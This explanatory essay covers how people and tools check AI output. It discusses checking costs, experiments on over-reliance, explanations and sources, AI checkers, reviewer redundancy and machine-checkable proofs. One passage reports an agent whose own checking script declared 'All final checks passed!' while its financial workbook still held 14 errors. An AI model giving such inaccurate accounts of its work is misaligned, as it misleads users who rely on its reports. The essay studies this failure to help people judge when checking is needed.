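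Let *p* be the chance that a document contains an error that checking would catch, *q* the chance that someone else would notice it later, *L* the cost to the signer if they do, and *C* the cost of checking. If money is all that matters to the signer, checking pays only when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a brief has a 5 percent chance of containing an invented case, the other side or the judge would have a 50 percent chance of noticing it, and the penalty is the median $3,000. The expected penalty is then $75. If checking takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $600, so a purely selfish lawyer would not check unless the penalty exceeded $24,000. But if the error would cost the client $50,000 whether or not anybody noticed it, checking is worth $2,500 to the client. Apart from the $3,000, these numbers are invented, and most lawyers also care about their clients, reputations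 and licences. Still, the example shows how a document can go unchecked when the signer bears only a small part of the harm.

Some workplace evidence is consistent with this. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a study of service workers who neglected to check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. In the formula, *q* was close to zero, so a larger penalty would have made little difference.

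A penalty can also make records less accurate, because it gives people a reason to hide mistakes. The Post Office kept quiet about Horizon's bugs because it feared what they would do to its prosecutions and reputation. American aviation separates correction from punishment. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and other pilots can learn from the report. The courts that promise lighter sanctions for candour are trying something similar, but their approach has limits too. An Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised that it would not happen again and then, according to a judge quoted by Scientific American, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

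Thermometers depend on people who have a reason to correct them, though that reason need not be fear of punishment. Scientists compared the early instruments because they wanted to know the temperature. Today a manufacturer whose thermometers read five degrees too low would lose customers and might have to recall the thermometers. A shop manager can rely on a thermometer without knowing who checked it, because the checking was done before she bought it. When an AI answers a question about her own freezer, usually nobody has checked the answer yet, and she may be the only person who can.

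## How well people and tools check AI output

A shop manager who doubts an AI answer about her freezer can check it in several ways. These checks differ in how much work they take and, more importantly, in which errors they can reveal.

### Five ways to check an answer

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how the answer reads | Absurdities and contradictions | Anything plausible |
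| Asking the same system again | Random slips | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Following the citations | Invented sources and false quotations | Errors in the source, and whatever the answer leaves out |
| Reconciling with an independent figure | Most errors that change the total, including omissions | Errors that cancel out |
| Recomputing from the original data | Wrong arithmetic, formulas and copying | Errors in the data, and misreadings that the checker shares |

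Careful reading takes little effort and sometimes catches errors in AI output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI answer stating that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The same answer gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half.

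Asking a system to check its own work amounts to asking the same source again. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), an agent was building a financial model of the retailer TJX when two programming errors stopped its code. It fixed both and ran its own checking script, which printed "All final checks passed!" The workbook still contained 14 Excel errors and failed 13 of the researchers' 22 strict tests. The agent had received error messages about the programming errors but not about the Excel errors.

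*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that an AI system may misrepresent the sources it cites, so checking a citation requires reading the relevant passage as well as confirming that the page exists.

Reconciliation can catch an error even when the checker has never seen the calculation. Sutter County could tell that California had overpaid it by comparing the payment with the amount due, without opening the state's spreadsheet. That comparison could not show that a row in the spreadsheet had shifted.

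Recomputing can also locate the error. *MBABench-2.0* reports that an agent entered a tax payment in a cash forecast as money coming in, a mistake that someone reworking the forecast from the payroll records will find. But recalculating the agent's own workbook only confirms that the results follow from its formulas. The stronger agents failed mostly through misreading and poor judgement, so checking formulas will probably catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, and the checker will have to go back to the original request.

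The ranking also depends on what went wrong. Anyone who recomputed the school fair's takings from the stall counts would get £4,310 again, because the extra £250 was in the counts. Only comparing the total with the bank deposit revealed a problem.

### How often people accept wrong answers

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States and found wide awareness that AI systems make things up. Experiments suggest that this awareness does little to protect people.

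Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A classic puzzle of this kind asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

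People with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time. People with access solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8 percent for people who worked alone.

The 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers unaided. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, more than their accuracy did, and it did not fall significantly among people whose chatbot was wrong more often.

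In a later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer, were entered in a lottery and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, which people at work often don't get.

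### Whether explanations and sources help

Kim and her colleagues tested explanations and source links, two features that many chatbots now include. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some of the AI answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

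| What came with the AI answer | People agreed when it was wrong | People agreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the high percentages. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

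Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of the difference. The sources in the experiment were all real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer more convincing.

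Three of the twelve wrong explanations, including the one about Brazil, contradicted the answer they were meant to support. People agreed with those answers less often, but still 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when the wrong explanation was consistent with the answer.

People who reject more wrong answers when they see sources without an explanation may also reject more right ones. By the figures in the table, sources alone lead to more right answers overall than sources with an explanation only if the AI system is right less than about 57 percent of the time. If the system were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get 69 percent of the questions right with sources alone and 74 percent with both. They would get 90 percent right by accepting every answer.

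That comparison is a demanding test of human checkers, but another experiment had a similar result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people working with an AI system were more accurate than the system alone, though they did give less weight to its wrong guesses. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the system had got wrong.

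Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which such measures reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. According to research reviewed in *PaperTrail* (2026), withholding the direct answer can also reduce over-reliance, but it often takes more time and does not reliably help people decide when to rely on the system.

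### Confidence and checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe real tasks they had done with it. The workers gave 936 usable examples and reported thinking critically in 59 percent of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to judge the AI's answer, raised those odds by about a third.

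These are correlations between people's own reports, and the survey did not measure how many errors workers missed. Workers may sensibly check less when they know a system is good at a task. But people report the least scrutiny when they trust the system most, which suggests a practical problem, because misplaced trust would feel the same to them as well-founded trust.

Of the 319 workers, 125 mentioned testing output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. A nurse, for example, checked an AI-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 mentioned examining the sources that the AI system had cited.

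### AI systems as checkers

Checking takes time, so people may also use AI systems to do it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight models on 100 debugging tasks, in which experts had planted errors in financial workbooks. The workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and the instructions did not say what was wrong or where. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completely repaired the workbook in 12 percent of the tasks.

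It gave the right value for about half of the cells that needed to change. But a repair counted only if every cell in the workbook matched the experts' version, so a model could also fail by damaging a correct cell. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87 percent of the affected cells when the error was a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 27 percent when it was a wrong average and 18 percent, its lowest rate, when a formula displayed an error code. Error codes are easy to see, but the cause is often on another sheet. The model's most common failures across the benchmark were inspecting too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells.

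In June 2026, the website for *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) still listed 12 percent as the top debugging score, but its newest entries were from March. Scores on other spreadsheet tests have risen fast, so today's best models would probably do better.

An AI checker may also do better with a list of what to look for. The AI that graded the MBABench workbooks had such a list and missed only 11 percent of the faults that human experts found. This figure is not directly comparable with the debugging score, because finding a fault is easier than repairing it without breaking something else. Using a different company's model as the checker gives less protection than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes.

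Another option is to check an agent's plan before it starts. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people build spreadsheets with two versions of an Excel agent. One started work at once, and the other first asked questions and showed a plan that people could edit. People preferred the planning version and had less to refine afterwards, but the finished workbooks were not notably different. The tasks were open-ended, so the study does not show whether a plan would stop an agent from misreading a precise request, which is where a plan would seem most useful.

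### What one or two reviewers leave behind

Suppose an AI system writes a summary containing 20 figures, each with a 3 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the summary has a 46 percent chance of containing at least one wrong figure (1 − 0.97^20).

Suppose each figure in an AI output has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and a reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding each error, about the average for people who inspect spreadsheets. If she corrects the errors she finds without adding new ones, the chance that any given figure is still wrong falls to 1.2 percent.

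| Reviewers | Average number of errors left | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46% |
| One | 0.24 | 21% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 0.24 | 21% |
| Two who miss errors independently | 0.10 | 9% |

A second reviewer who misses exactly the errors the first missed adds nothing. Real reviewers usually fall between the last two rows. Panko's teams of three found 83 percent of errors, which would leave a 10 percent chance of an error in this summary. Three independent reviewers, each as good as Panko's individual reviewers, would leave only a 3 percent chance.

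The calculation also assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which overstates how well reviewers do. And it covers only the 20 figures on the page. A reviewer who checks the summary line by line will probably not notice if a twenty-first figure is missing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check some work almost completely. A proof written for the proof checker Lean gives the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof, and however many earlier attempts failed.

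Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication that OpenAI released in November 2026. The method taught in schools takes about *n*^3 arithmetic operations to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are grids of numbers. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The proof shows that for very large matrices the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25 operations. The result about the exponent is formalised in Lean, so sceptics can run the proof checker themselves and need little trust in OpenAI or its model.

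Readers still have to read the formal statement, because Lean does not check whether it matches what its author meant. If somebody defined a "profitable fair" so strictly that no fair could ever qualify, Lean would accept a proof that every profitable fair has a thousand stalls, since there could be no counterexample. For the matrix result, readers must check that the definitions of a matrix, an operation and the exponent are the usual ones. They also have to trust the kernel and confirm that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is normally much less work than following the proof.

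A spreadsheet can correctly calculate the wrong thing, just as a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. But a mathematical statement can be written out in full, while a request to an accountant usually depends on the firm's unwritten customs.

Programs can partly check some other kinds of work. They can run tests on code or look up whether a cited court case exists, but they can't establish in the same way whether a summary of a meeting is fair or a research finding is important. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers. People are left to check the work that AI does less reliably, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that they will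 miss many of the errors.

### How much checking a decision deserves

A check is worth its cost when:

reduction in the chance of an error × loss if the error stands > cost of the check

Suppose that using the summary with 20 figures would cost £1,000 on average if it contained an error, and that each review costs £150. The first reviewer lowers the chance of an error by about 24 percentage points, which is worth £240. A second, independent reviewer lowers it by another 12 points, which is worth £120, less than the review costs. If the loss were £10,000, both reviews would easily be worthwhile. A second reviewer who misses the same errors as the first would be a waste of money however large the loss.

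After one careful review, a different kind of check is often a better use of time than another reading. For example, comparing a summary's total with a bank statement might take five minutes and could reveal an omission that several readers would miss.

The loss from an error depends partly on whether anyone can undo the decision. The governors can correct a figure in their minutes at the next meeting, but a school can't recall an email to 500 parents that names the wrong person. Someone deciding how carefully to check should count the harm to other people as well as to themselves. The penalties for invented citations often fail to make lawyers do this.

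When an AI system repeats a task, an office can check a random sample of its output. If 100 randomly chosen invoices contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 percent, because a system with a 3 percent error rate would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 error-free invoices. The office can then check invoices less often until the model or the type of invoice changes.

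If the head teacher asks an AI system how much the fair's stalls took in total, and only wants to give parents a rough figure in the newsletter, a quick look at the answer is probably enough. But she should phone the volunteer before accusing a parent of losing £250.
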